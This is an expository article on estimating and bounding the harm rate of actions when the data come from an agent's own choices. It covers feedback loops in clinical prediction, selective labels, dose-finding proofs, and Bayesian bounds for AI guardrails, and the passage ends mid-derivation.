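# Learning about harm from data that an acting agent itself shapes

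## How an agent comes to shape its own evidence about harm

In statistics and machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action, observes part of the result, and uses what it has observed to choose again. It may be a robot, a recommendation program or a doctor. Because its choices affect what it observes next, its record of past harm is not a representative sample of what its actions do. This problem has been studied, mostly separately, by statisticians who analyse experiments that change midway, physicians who test new drugs at rising doses, economists who study judges and lenders, and computer scientists who build learning systems. They all want to know how often an action causes harm, and how far to trust an upper limit on that rate, when the data come from the agent's own actions.

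### A program that recommends treatments

Injury raises the risk of a blood clot in the leg, which can travel to the lungs and kill. Doctors therefore give injured patients blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. Suppose a hospital installs a program that recommends either an established thinner or a newer one for each patient. The program also suggests who should have an ultrasound scan for clots, and it drafts the clinical notes. Every night it updates its recommendations from the complications on record.

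Since January 2026, Utah has let a program make a narrower decision of this kind. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes the program, a chatbot called Doctronic that refills residents' prescriptions. Doctors reviewed every order at first, and the company expected to move to full automation soon. The imaginary hospital program goes further because it also learns from its results.

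Harm here means an outcome defined in advance, such as a clot or a major bleed within 90 days. The *harm rate* is the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to that outcome. The program's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action from what it has seen so far. The *propensity* of an action is its probability under the policy at the moment of choice. If a patient had a one-in-five chance of being given the newer blood thinner, the propensity of that action was 0.2. *Overlap* means that every action being judged had some chance of occurring in the data for every kind of patient in question. If the program never gives the newer blood thinner to people over 80, overlap fails for them.

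Textbook statistics mostly assumes independent and identically distributed data, in which every observation comes from the same source and none influences another. The share of complications in such data matches the true rate on average. The hospital program's data are *adaptive* because earlier outcomes influenced which actions it took later. Suppose the newer thinner has a true harm rate of 10% and the program tries it on one patient. If that patient has a complication, the program drops the drug for good; if not, it treats nine more. One time in ten, the recorded harm rate is 100%. The other nine times it is 9% on average, because the first of the ten patients had no complication. The overall average is 18.1%, nearly double the true rate, even though every entry is correct. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the size of this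 distortion for a common family of learning algorithms, whose recorded averages tend to make options look worse than they are.

### Four ways to shape the record

An agent shapes its evidence about harm most directly by choosing what to try. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model trained on patients from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for someone with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%, so this patient and others like them die without it. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival. That figure may be accurate for patients who don't get ECMO, but the recent data include no such patients who did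 get it, so if the machines have improved since 2020, the hospital will not find out.

The program also influences whose outcomes are detected. Leg clots often cause no symptoms, so the number on record depends on who gets a scan. *Ultrasound surveillance for deep venous thrombosis and subsequent venous thromboembolism in adults* (Al-Sharydah, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2023) reviews a randomised trial with 1,989 injured patients. Doctors scanned one group on days one, three and seven and weekly after that, and the other group only when they suspected a clot. They found 124 clots below the knee in the first group and 8 in the second. Above the knee, the numbers were 19 and 8. At 90 days the clot rates did not differ significantly. Because random assignment had made the groups alike at the start, the fifteenfold difference in below-knee clots found in hospital is very largely due to the extra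 scanning.

The same thing happens between hospitals. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) found that hospitals with higher quality scores did more to prevent clots yet recorded higher clot rates. According to MDedge's account of the study, the hospitals that scanned least diagnosed 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, while those that scanned most diagnosed 13.5. Outcomes that are recorded only when someone makes a certain decision are called *selective labels*. The usual example is bail, which *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) sets out formally. A court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases them. The closely related term in diagnostic medicine is verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026)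 notes, and the literature on it goes back to 1983.

A program also affects the people and surroundings that it observes next. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the warning counts as a false alarm. The better the staff respond, the less accurate the model appears. A program retrained on these patients without accounting for their treatment would learn to rate them as low-risk. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory of predictions that change the outcome they predict because people act on them. Lenders and courts can face this problem together with selective labels, because their scoring rule changes the population they score and also determines whose outcomes they see. *Performative Prediction with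 Selective Labels* (2026) models this combination.

Finally, the program may affect how harm gets written down. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, already do this. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an oncology practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe. They caution that such rises often reflect details that busy clinicians used to leave out. Someone reading the records without knowing about the scribe could mistake the increase for sicker patients.

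Scribes can also add unconfirmed information. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, took 300 hospital admissions, had one language model insert an unconfirmed diagnosis into an existing note, and had another write a summary of the hospital stay. The main model they tested included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it does not. It nearly always stated the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not detect the change. The insertions were artificial, and a clinician who reviewed 24 of them judged only 14 to be unsupported, so these rates should not be applied to working hospitals. The experiment does show how an unconfirmed diagnosis can pass from one document to the next, and *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability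 and diagnostic reliability* (2026) predicts that future medical models will learn increasingly from text that earlier models wrote.

### What a known policy can repair

Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, give a formula that helps to sort these influences. In each round $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $l_t$. The probability of the whole record is then a product,

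$$p = q_0(l_0)\prod_t g_t(a_t \mid \text{past})\; q(l_t \mid \text{past}, a_t).$$

The agent sets the factor $g_t$, which is the propensity. The factor $q$ describes how the world responds, and the harm rate is a feature of $q$. The formula requires that $q$ stay the same from round to round and that $l_t$ contain the outcome of interest.

When the program shapes its data only by choosing treatments, its influence is entirely in $g_t$, which the hospital can log. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on the fact that the probability each candidate policy gives to each action is known, even though the world's response is not. An analyst can therefore reweight past cases by how much more likely a new policy is to take the recorded action than the old one was, which statisticians call importance weighting. This method needs overlap between the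 policies. As Wang and colleagues point out, a policy without any randomness gives each action a propensity of either 0 or 1, and reweighting cannot supply cases that never occurred. The method also needs the true propensities. If doctors overrule the program whenever a patient looks frail to them, and nobody records the frailty, the program's log no longer gives the true probability that a patient received each drug.

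A similar correction is possible when outcomes are observed selectively, but it requires stricter conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single value for each measure it studies if the decision to observe depended only on recorded information and every case had a real chance of being observed. If the decision-maker also saw something that was not recorded, as a judge does in a courtroom, the paper obtains only a range for these measures.

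Knowing the policy helps much less once the program changes its patients or their carers, because $q$ itself then changes. Prinster and colleagues say their claim holds if the environment is stationary. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that data gathered under one model in general provide no information about how another would perform once deployed. A hospital can still learn the effect of its current program by randomly assigning it to some wards and not others, as Balcarcel and colleagues recommend, but each new program would need its own trial.

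Propensities cannot correct a distorted record, because $l_t$ is then a description of harm that the program helped to write. Someone has to measure harm another way, and the result depends heavily on the method. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial scribes against the consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. When they varied the standard of review on a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

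### What the data could settle, and how close a bound comes

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its exact value. Estimation means getting close to that value with the data at hand. Suppose the hospital program treats 1,000 patients and orders scans for the 400 it rates as most at risk. The scans, which we assume are always correct, find clots in 20 of them, or 5%. The margin of error on that 5% is about two percentage points either way with 400 patients, and would be about a fifth of a point with 40,000. But these data don't identify the clot rate among all 1,000 patients, which could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 600 unscanned patients had a clot, to 62%, if all of them did. Treating a hundred times as many patients under the same scanning rule would not narrow that range. If the program had chosen the 400 at random, 5% would have been a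 fair estimate for all 1,000.

Narrowing such a range requires either assumptions or a different kind of data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range for the most severe losses and ranks the missing outcomes by how much ambiguity each would remove relative to the cost of collecting it. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) proposes collecting new cases where overlap is missing, so that the gap shrinks over time. Sometimes the missing outcomes can't be collected. In brain injury prognosis, for example, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed, so *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the other patients.

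An upper limit on the harm rate is a *valid bound* if it is correct with at least the stated probability. Its *tightness* is how close it lies to the true rate. A bound of 100% is always valid but useless. For the Utah program, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic reported 2,317 refill requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, and the company says there were no adverse events. Suppose the AI completed a full 600, and assume that each refill carried the same harm rate $h$ and that any harm would have been detected. The chance of 600 refills without harm is then $(1-h)^{600}$, which drops below 5% once $h$ exceeds about 0.5%. So 0.5% is a valid bound at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the bound is still valid but 50 times too high. It also covers only refills like those the AI completed, and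 the system is designed to call a clinician when its own rules require it, which may well remove the harder requests.

Bounds on harm usually have to be looser to remain valid when the data are adaptive. The 0.5% bound is valid only if somebody fixed the number 600 beforehand. A company that can stop counting on a good day needs a bound that holds on every day it might stop. Many learning algorithms come with such bounds, but Bibaut and Kallus call them "generally very big", because they rest on conservative, all-purpose inequalities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard one, gives 5.0% for the same 600 clean refills. Splitting the 5% allowance for error equally among 600 possible stopping points makes the bound hold at all of them, but raises it to 8.8%. Bounds meant to hold whatever the agent chooses, including Bayesian ones that weigh rival hypotheses about how harm arises, also have to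 balance validity against tightness.

### Why harm is harder to learn than reward

Much of this also applies to reward, the score that an agent tries to raise, but rare harms take far more data to measure. A couple of hundred patients are enough to distinguish a drug that relieves pain in 60% of people from one that relieves it in 40%. By the arithmetic used for Utah, supporting the claim that a drug causes a fatal reaction in at most 1 in 10,000 patients takes about 30,000 patients with no fatal reactions.

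Harm can also cut off an agent's data because, as Prinster and colleagues observe, an agent that violates its safety limits may have to go offline. In serious settings, nobody may be willing to collect data from an unsafe policy in the first place, so the hospital has to judge a bold policy from the records of a cautious one. Prinster and colleagues warn that the natural approach, estimating the risk of every candidate policy and deploying the boldest that still looks safe, favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too low. Suppose 20 policies all have a true harm rate of 3%, and the hospital tests each on 100 different patients. Each policy has about a 5% chance of showing no complications, but the chance that at least one does is 62%.

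The last difficulty is that the agent is supposed to avoid harmful actions, which are the ones whose harm rates it most needs to learn. If the hospital program underestimates the danger of the newer blood thinner, it keeps prescribing the drug, and complications in later patients correct the estimate. But if the first patient to take the drug has a complication, which happens one time in ten, the program records a harm rate of 100% and never prescribes the drug again, so it gets no new data to correct the overestimate.

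## Proofs that some harm rates cannot be learned

A short proof shows that, for some policies, no statistical method can recover the true harm rate of an abandoned drug from the rest of the hospital's record.

### Two worlds with the same record

Two worlds can differ only in the effect of one action, which never causes harm in the safe world and always causes it in the harmful one. Under its policy, an agent never takes this action. The probability of any record is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the world's responses to them. The action probabilities are the same in both worlds because they depend only on the policy and the past record. The response probabilities are the same because the worlds differ only after an action the agent never takes. Each possible record therefore has the same probability in both worlds.

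Any estimate of the harm rate is calculated from the record, so it also has the same distribution in both worlds. A method that reports less than 50% in the safe world 95 times out of 100 does the same in the harmful world, where the right answer is 100%. Longer records don't help, because they also have the same distribution in both worlds. An upper bound that is valid at 95% confidence must be 100% at least 95% of the time in the harmful world, and therefore in the safe world too. More generally, a valid upper bound cannot reliably fall below the highest harm rate among all worlds that would produce the same observations.

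A *guardrail* is a check that blocks a proposed action when its estimated harm rate is too high. Suppose the hospital's guardrail blocks the newer blood thinner for every patient over 80. After ten years the log holds thousands of blocked prescriptions and no bleeds caused by the drug in that age group. The log would look the same if the drug were harmless to them. The hospital can measure how these patients fare on the older drug, but not what harm the blocks prevented. This is another case of selective labels. The only valid upper bound on the blocked drug's harm rate is 100%, and a guardrail that uses that bound will keep blocking the drug.

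Many guardrails start with a little data, which can help distinguish the two worlds. Suppose an action causes harm 10% of the time in one world and 50% of the time in the other. If its only trial caused harm, that result favours the more harmful world by five to one. If the guardrail blocks the action from then on, the agent will never have stronger evidence than that.

### Why overestimates of harm last

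An agent chooses between a known action, which causes harm 30% of the time, and a new one, which causes harm 10% of the time. It knows the first rate but not the second. It starts with a Beta(1,3) prior for the new action's harm rate, which is equivalent to having seen one harm and three safe outcomes, so its initial estimate is 25%. Each new outcome adds one to the matching count, so after $n$ trials of the new action with $k$ harms, the estimate is $(1+k)/(4+n)$. The agent always takes the action with the lower estimated harm rate.

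It therefore begins with the new action. With a probability of 10%, the first trial causes harm, the estimate rises to 2/5, or 40%, and the agent switches to the known action. The estimate then stays at 40% permanently, because the outcomes of the known action give no information about the new one. If the first trial is safe, the estimate falls to 20% and the agent tries again. A harm on the second trial raises it to 2/6, or 33%, and the agent again switches permanently. The chance that the agent switches within the first two trials is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. After two safe trials, a single harm is no longer enough to make the agent switch, but several harms can be. Including all later trials, the chance of switching is about 23%, if the agent stays with the new action when the estimates tie. An agent that switches goes on to cause harm three times as often as it would with the new action.

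Now suppose the new action harms half the time, so the starting estimate of 25% is too low. The agent keeps taking the action while its estimate is below 30%, and the outcomes push the estimate towards 50%, so the agent is certain to drop the action eventually. Three in four such agents do so by the second trial. Once an agent drops the action, it stops learning about it, so its estimate can remain wrong. An agent that stops after a harm on the first trial has chosen correctly but keeps an estimate of 40%, when the true rate is 50%.

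Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which avoids even cold stove lids after sitting on a hot one. They argue that people and organisations may appear to dislike risk simply because they repeat what has worked, which biases them against risky and novel options. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but it also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

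In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains even if the learner only tries a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it altogether. When the hospital program dropped a drug with a true harm rate of 10% after a complication in the first patient, the recorded rate averaged 18.1%. If the program instead gave the drug to one more patient before dropping it, the average would still be 13.6%. Denrell also shows that most learners who apply Bayes' rule underestimate the value of an option, so careful updating doesn't prevent the bias.

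### Incomplete learning

The agent in the example is short-sighted, since it never acts in order to learn. Planning ahead helps but doesn't remove the problem. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who has a few prices to choose from and doesn't know how many customers will buy at each. The seller plans ahead to maximise total profit, with later profit counting for less. Even the optimal policy does not guarantee that the seller eventually learns the demand, as *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises the result. Trying another price costs money now, and after enough bad sales the discounted value of learning the demand no longer covers that cost. Economists call this incomplete learning.

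Learning can also stop while the agent seems to keep experimenting. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two-thirds and wants the most revenue from the next customer will charge exactly 1. Whether or not the customer buys, the result was equally likely under both formulas, so the seller's belief and price stay the same. The best price is 0.78 if the first formula is true and 1.33 if the second is.

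A seller is unlikely to start at exactly that belief, but Harrison and colleagues show that short-sighted pricing can converge to it. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) explains that near the uninformative action, each observation moves the belief only slightly, so the belief moves away slowly and can easily drift closer. The paper proves that the belief can converge in this way even under the optimal policy of an agent that values experimentation, provided the agent discounts the future heavily enough. In medicine, the uninformative action would be a dose at which two rival toxicity curves cross.

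Control engineers found the same limit in the 1970s. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, analysed a controller that repeatedly picks the model that best fits its data and then applies the control rule assigned to that model. They proved that the controller settles on a model that correctly predicts what happens under the rule it ends up using, but that may be wrong about every other action.

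If the controller's rule is always the best one for its current model, the remaining error runs in one direction, as Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Their argument concerns reward, but it carries over to an agent that minimises harm. Write $H(\theta,\pi)$ for the long-run harm rate of policy $\pi$ if model $\theta$ is true. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model on which the agent settles, $\hat\pi$ the policy that is best under that model, and $p$ the truth. Then

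$$\min_\pi H(\hat\theta,\pi) = H(\hat\theta,\hat\pi) = H(p,\hat\pi) \ge \min_\pi H(p,\pi).$$

The first equality holds because $\hat\pi$ is best under $\hat\theta$. The second is Borkar and Varaiya's result, and the inequality holds because no policy can have a harm rate below the true minimum. The agent can therefore overestimate the lowest harm rate it can achieve, but it cannot underestimate it. In the earlier example, an agent that has dropped the new action believes its lowest achievable harm rate is 30%, when it is actually 10%.

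### Trials that settle on the wrong dose

Early cancer trials look for the *maximum tolerated dose*, the dose whose rate of serious side effects is closest to a chosen target, and they often give each new patient the dose that currently looks right. *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* (Azriel, Mandel and Rinott, 2010) assumes only a fixed list of doses and a toxicity rate that rises with the dose. It proves that no trial design is certain to settle on the maximum tolerated dose under every rising toxicity curve, where settling means giving that dose to every patient from some point on. A trial that always gives the next patient its current estimate therefore cannot have a consistent estimate, one that is certain to converge to the right dose whatever the curve. If it did, the trial would always settle on the right dose, which the theorem rules out.

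The proof compares two possible worlds. Let the target toxicity rate be 30% and let there be three doses. In the first world their toxicity rates are 10%, 25% and 45%, so the middle dose is the right one because it is closest to the target. In the second world the rates are 10%, 25% and 32%, so the highest dose is the right one. Suppose a design always settles on the right dose. In the first world there must then be some early sequence of doses and reactions after which the design has a positive chance of giving the middle dose forever. That sequence can also occur in the second world, because every reaction that is possible in one world is possible in the other. After it, the chance of giving only the middle dose forever is the same in both worlds, because that dose has a toxicity rate of 25% in both. The design therefore has a positive chance of settling on the wrong dose in the second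 world, which contradicts the assumption.

That chance depends on the trial's design. Suppose a trial permanently drops the highest dose if the first three patients given it all react badly. It will drop the dose 9.1% of the time in the first world, where that is the right decision, and 3.3% of the time in the second, where it is a mistake.

The theorem is about trials that never end, but real trials are small. In simulations by Azriel and colleagues with 50 patients and toxicity rates that rose slowly over six doses, none of the six designs found the right dose in more than about a third of trials. At that size, the shortage of patients is a bigger obstacle than the problem the theorem describes. Adding patients would fix the shortage, but it would not correct a trial that has settled on the wrong dose.

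Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011), in *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, measured how often this happens by simulating 10,000 trials for each set-up. What they call "best intention" designs give each patient the dose that seems best at the time. In the simplest set-up, the response rose in a straight line with the dose, and the aim was to find the dose that produces a given response. With a start-up group of two patients, 1.9% of trials were stuck at the highest or lowest permitted dose after 100 patients, and 1.8% after 400.

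The results were much worse when the aim was to find the peak of a curve that rises and then falls. After 100 patients, 11.3% of trials were stuck at an end of the dose range, and after 400 patients 10.9% were. Many others converged to wrong doses in between. The spread of the final estimates fell only from 0.42 to 0.41, though four times as many patients should roughly halve it. Starting with 12 patients instead of three cut the share stuck after 400 patients to 1.5%. Fedorov and colleagues also tested a design that chooses the doses where its predictions are least certain, with a penalty for doses far from the apparent best, and none of those trials got stuck. They warn that someone watching a best intention trial could mistake its steady doses for success.

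A different rule for when to change doses can avoid some of these traps. *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs* (Oron, Azriel and Hoff, 2018) compares two designs. The "point" design gives each patient the dose whose observed toxicity rate is nearest the target. If the first patients at the right dose all react badly, its observed rate is 100%, the dose below looks closer to any target under 50%, and the trial never goes back. The "interval" design considers only the current dose. It stays there while the observed rate is inside a set interval around the target, moves up one dose if the rate is below the interval, and moves down one if it is above. An interval trial cannot stay forever at a dose whose true rate is outside the interval unless it has no dose left to move to, because the observed rate approaches the true rate as more patients are treated.

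Oron and colleagues prove that the interval design is certain to settle on the maximum tolerated dose if that is the only dose whose true rate lies in the interval. If no dose qualifies and the target lies within the range of the doses' rates, the trial eventually alternates between the two doses on either side of the target. If several qualify, it settles on one of them, which may not be the best. This guarantee is compatible with the theorem because it covers only curves with exactly one dose in the interval. With an interval from 20% to 40%, the design is certain to find the middle dose in the first of the two worlds above. In the second world, the doses with rates of 25% and 32% both qualify, and the trial may settle on the one with a rate of 25%.

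To see how often the condition holds, Oron and colleagues generated 2,500 varied toxicity curves with five doses and a target of 30%. With an interval of ten percentage points either side of the target, a trial was guaranteed to find the dose closest to the target for 36% of the curves. For another 56%, it was guaranteed only to find some dose inside the interval. A trial that accepts any dose in that interval can therefore nearly always find one in the long run, even when it might not find the closest.

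### The price of escaping the limit

The two-worlds argument fails once some observation is more likely in one world than in the other, and an agent can make this happen by occasionally taking the doubtful action. Azriel and colleagues designed a randomised trial that does this. When the estimated rates of two neighbouring doses lie on either side of the target for the $k$th time, the trial gives the less promising dose with probability $1/k$. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so both doses keep receiving patients, the estimate converges to the right dose, and the chance that a patient gets that dose approaches 100%. In the first 1,000 such choices, only seven or eight patients would be expected to receive the less promising dose. With a probability of $1/k^2$, the expected number would never reach two, and the trial would eventually stop experimenting and could again settle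 on the wrong dose. In small trials, the design works better with more exploration than $1/k$ provides. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), engineers have used the same idea by adding gradually fading disturbances to a controller.

A guardrail could let through a random one in 100 of the actions it would otherwise block. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of these actions cause harm would take about 300 exceptions, none of them harmful, and so about 30,000 attempts. If the blocked drug kills half the patients who take it, the hospital will find out much sooner, from the deaths. For harm that severe, random exceptions may be unacceptable at any rate.

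Requiring a fixed number of trials limits the harm from testing and makes a lasting error less likely, but does not rule it out. If the agent with the Beta(1,3) prior has to try the new action ten times before dropping it, the share of agents that wrongly abandon it falls from about 23% to about 3%. If the new action causes harm half the time, those ten trials cause five harms on average, compared with three for the known action.

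Optimism can replace random trials. Since the lasting errors are pessimistic, Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982 to tilt the estimate towards models in which the agent could do better. The tilt must grow without limit, but more slowly than the amount of data. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) added such a tilt to DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. On a standard set of Atari games with limited playing time, its average score rose from 97% to 153% of the human level. Mistakes in these games harm nobody, but an agent that applied the same optimism to harm would treat untested actions as safer than its data suggest, and it would discover its mistakes by causing harm.

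Shared structure between actions lets an agent learn about one action by taking another. If a toxicity curve has a single unknown parameter, the rate at one dose determines the rates at all other doses. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller with two candidate demand curves identifies the true one exponentially fast by avoiding the price where they cross. Mandl proved in 1974 that a controller's estimate converges to the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every situation. That condition fails even for a choice between two unrelated actions.

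Weaker assumptions can fail to put an upper limit on harm where one is needed. If we assume only that harm rises with the dose, a toxicity of 25% at the middle dose is an upper limit for lower doses but only a lower limit for higher ones. Azriel and colleagues' theorem already assumes that harm rises with the dose, and their argument also covers models with two or more parameters.

Relying on shared structure requires the assumption behind it to be true, and an agent cannot check that assumption at doses it never gives. The best-known convergence proof for one-parameter designs requires that fitting the model to the true harm rate at any single dose always yields the right dose. In simulations by Oron and colleagues, this held for 1.7% of the curves with five doses and 0.8% of those with ten. Weaker conditions, which other researchers have conjectured are enough for convergence, held for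 a further 25% and 44%, respectively.

Outside data can also distinguish between harm rates that fit the agent's own data equally well, if someone else has taken the action and recorded the result. The data may come from an earlier trial, another hospital, or a mentor whom the agent can ask. The hospital that blocks the newer blood thinner for patients over 80 could use records from one that prescribes it to them, though those patients will have borne the drug's risk. It would then have to assume that the drug affects both hospitals' patients alike, which it cannot confirm from its own records because they contain no patient over 80 who took the drug.

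## Proofs of bounds that hold whatever the agent chooses

If a blocked drug could have any harm rate, the only valid upper bound on that rate is 100%. A hospital can get a tighter bound if it starts with a list of possible explanations of what the drug does and a weight for how plausible each one is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a bound built this way stays valid however the agent picks its actions. The intended use is in guardrails for AI systems. Tests of such systems give no guarantee when they find nothing wrong, and Bengio calls them useful but insufficient in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

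### Theories and their weights

A *theory* here is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. The *prior* gives each theory a weight before any data arrive, and the weights add up to 1. The *posterior* is the weight afterwards. To calculate it, multiply each theory's prior by the probability that the theory gives to the record, then rescale so that the weights again add up to 1:

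$$P(i\mid z_{1:t})=\frac{P(i)\,P_i(z_{1:t})}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(z_{1:t})}.$$

Suppose the hospital considers two theories about the newer blood thinner in patients over 80. Under the mild theory, 2% of them have a major bleed, and under the severe theory, 50% do. The hospital gives the mild theory a prior probability of 99% and the severe theory 1%. If the first patient has a major bleed, the probability of the severe theory rises to 20%. Otherwise, it falls to 0.5%.

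Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The average of the members' predictions can be too low if the right member is in the minority, but the highest prediction is always at least as high as the right member's. In the hospital's case, the weighted average before any data is 2.5% and the highest prediction is 50%. But a long list of theories will nearly always include a far-fetched one that predicts disaster, so a useful bound has to exclude the implausible theories while keeping the true one.

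### Independent data

The simpler of the paper's two results assumes that all observations are independent and come from the same source. It also assumes that the theories can be listed one by one, that no two are identical, and that the true theory has some prior weight. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 100%. To bound the harm from an action, multiply each theory's posterior by the harm rate it predicts, and use the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Call that theory $\tilde\tau$, the true theory $\tau^*$, and their predicted harm rates $h(\tilde\tau)$ and $h(\tau^*)$. Once the true theory has the highest posterior of all,

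$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^*)$ shows that $h(\tilde\tau)$ is at least the true harm rate.

The theorem guarantees that this point will come, but not when. Suppose an action causes harm either 10% or 50% of the time, the two theories start out equally likely, and the truth is 50%. The first three uses are all harmless one time in eight. The 10% theory then has a posterior of 85%, and its posterior times its harm rate is 0.085, against 0.073 for the true theory, so the method reports a harm rate of 10%. More data would correct the mistake, since each harm multiplies the odds on the true theory by 5 and each harmless use multiplies them by only 0.56, but those data would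 include more harm. The theorem also doesn't apply if a guardrail decides which actions go ahead, because the observations are then no longer independent.

### When the agent chooses the data

For dependent data, each theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, including the agent's own actions. The agent may never observe anything that distinguishes the true theory from a rival, so the true theory's posterior probability may never approach 100%. Bengio and colleagues instead use the fact that this probability is unlikely ever to fall very far.

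Let $W_t$ be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory after $t$ observations. If the severe theory is true, $W$ starts at 100. The next patient to take the drug has a one-half probability of bleeding. $W$ falls to 4.96 if the patient bleeds and rises to 195.04 otherwise. These values average to 100, so $W$ stays the same on average.

A quantity is a *supermartingale* if its expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value. $W$ always has this property. Write $w_j$ for the current posterior of theory $j$, $P_j(z)$ for the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, and a star for the true theory. Then

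$$E[W_{t+1}]=\sum_z P_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w_*\,P_*(z)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_*}\sum_j w_j\sum_z P_j(z)=\frac{1}{w_*}=W_t.$$

The true probability $P_*(z)$ cancels, and the remaining sums equal 1. The inequality is there because the sum on the left skips observations that are impossible under the true theory.

By *Ville's inequality* (1939), if a supermartingale is never negative and starts at $W_0$, the probability that it ever reaches $\lambda$ is at most $W_0/\lambda$. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price never rises in expectation. The chance that the price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in 20, because otherwise an investor could expect a profit by buying now and selling at that point. When $W$ rises twentyfold, the posterior of the true theory falls twentyfold. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that posterior never drops below $\delta$ times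 its prior.

With a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the floor is 0.0005. Suppose the hospital gives the drug to everyone over 80. If none of the first five patients has a bleed, the posterior falls below the floor. When the severe theory is true, this happens 3.1% of the time. Longer sequences of outcomes that also take the posterior below the floor bring the total to about 3.4%, within the 5% that the theorem allows.

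### Why the policy drops out

The calculation of $E[W_{t+1}]$ takes the past as given, so it works for any rule by which the agent picks its next action from the past. If the policy is known, it also disappears from the posterior. Every theory's probability for the record contains the same propensities, so they cancel. What remains, in the notation of Bibaut and Kallus, is the probability $q_i$ that theory $i$ gives to each observation $l_t$ after action $a_t$:

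$$P(i\mid\text{record})=\frac{P(i)\prod_t q_i(l_t\mid\text{past},a_t)}{\sum_j P(j)\prod_t q_j(l_t\mid\text{past},a_t)}.$$

A patient's outcome changes the posterior by the same amount whether the program had a 20% or a 0.1% chance of giving that patient the newer drug. The Bayesian bound therefore needs no overlap to be valid. Importance weighting, by contrast, would typically count the patient with the 0.1% chance 200 times as heavily as the one with the 20% chance.

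The propensities do not cancel if doctors overrule the program because a patient is frail in ways that nobody records. The choice of drug then carries information about the patient, so each theory has to describe how the doctors choose, and the true theory has to do so correctly.

*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) relies on a related property of Bayesian inference. Rules for when to stop and what to test next do not change the posterior if they depend only on data already seen. This guarantee holds on average when the truth is drawn from the prior and the model is exactly correct. According to the paper, neither condition holds in practice. Bengio and colleagues' result holds for each possible truth with prior weight, not just on average, but it still requires one theory on the list to be exactly right.

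### From the posterior to a bound on harm

A floor under the posterior of the true theory immediately gives a bound on harm. With $h_i$ for the harm rate that theory $i$ predicts and $h_*$ for the true rate, the following holds at all times with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$h_*\;\le\;\max_i\frac{P(i\mid z_{1:t})\,h_i}{\delta\,P(i^*)},$$

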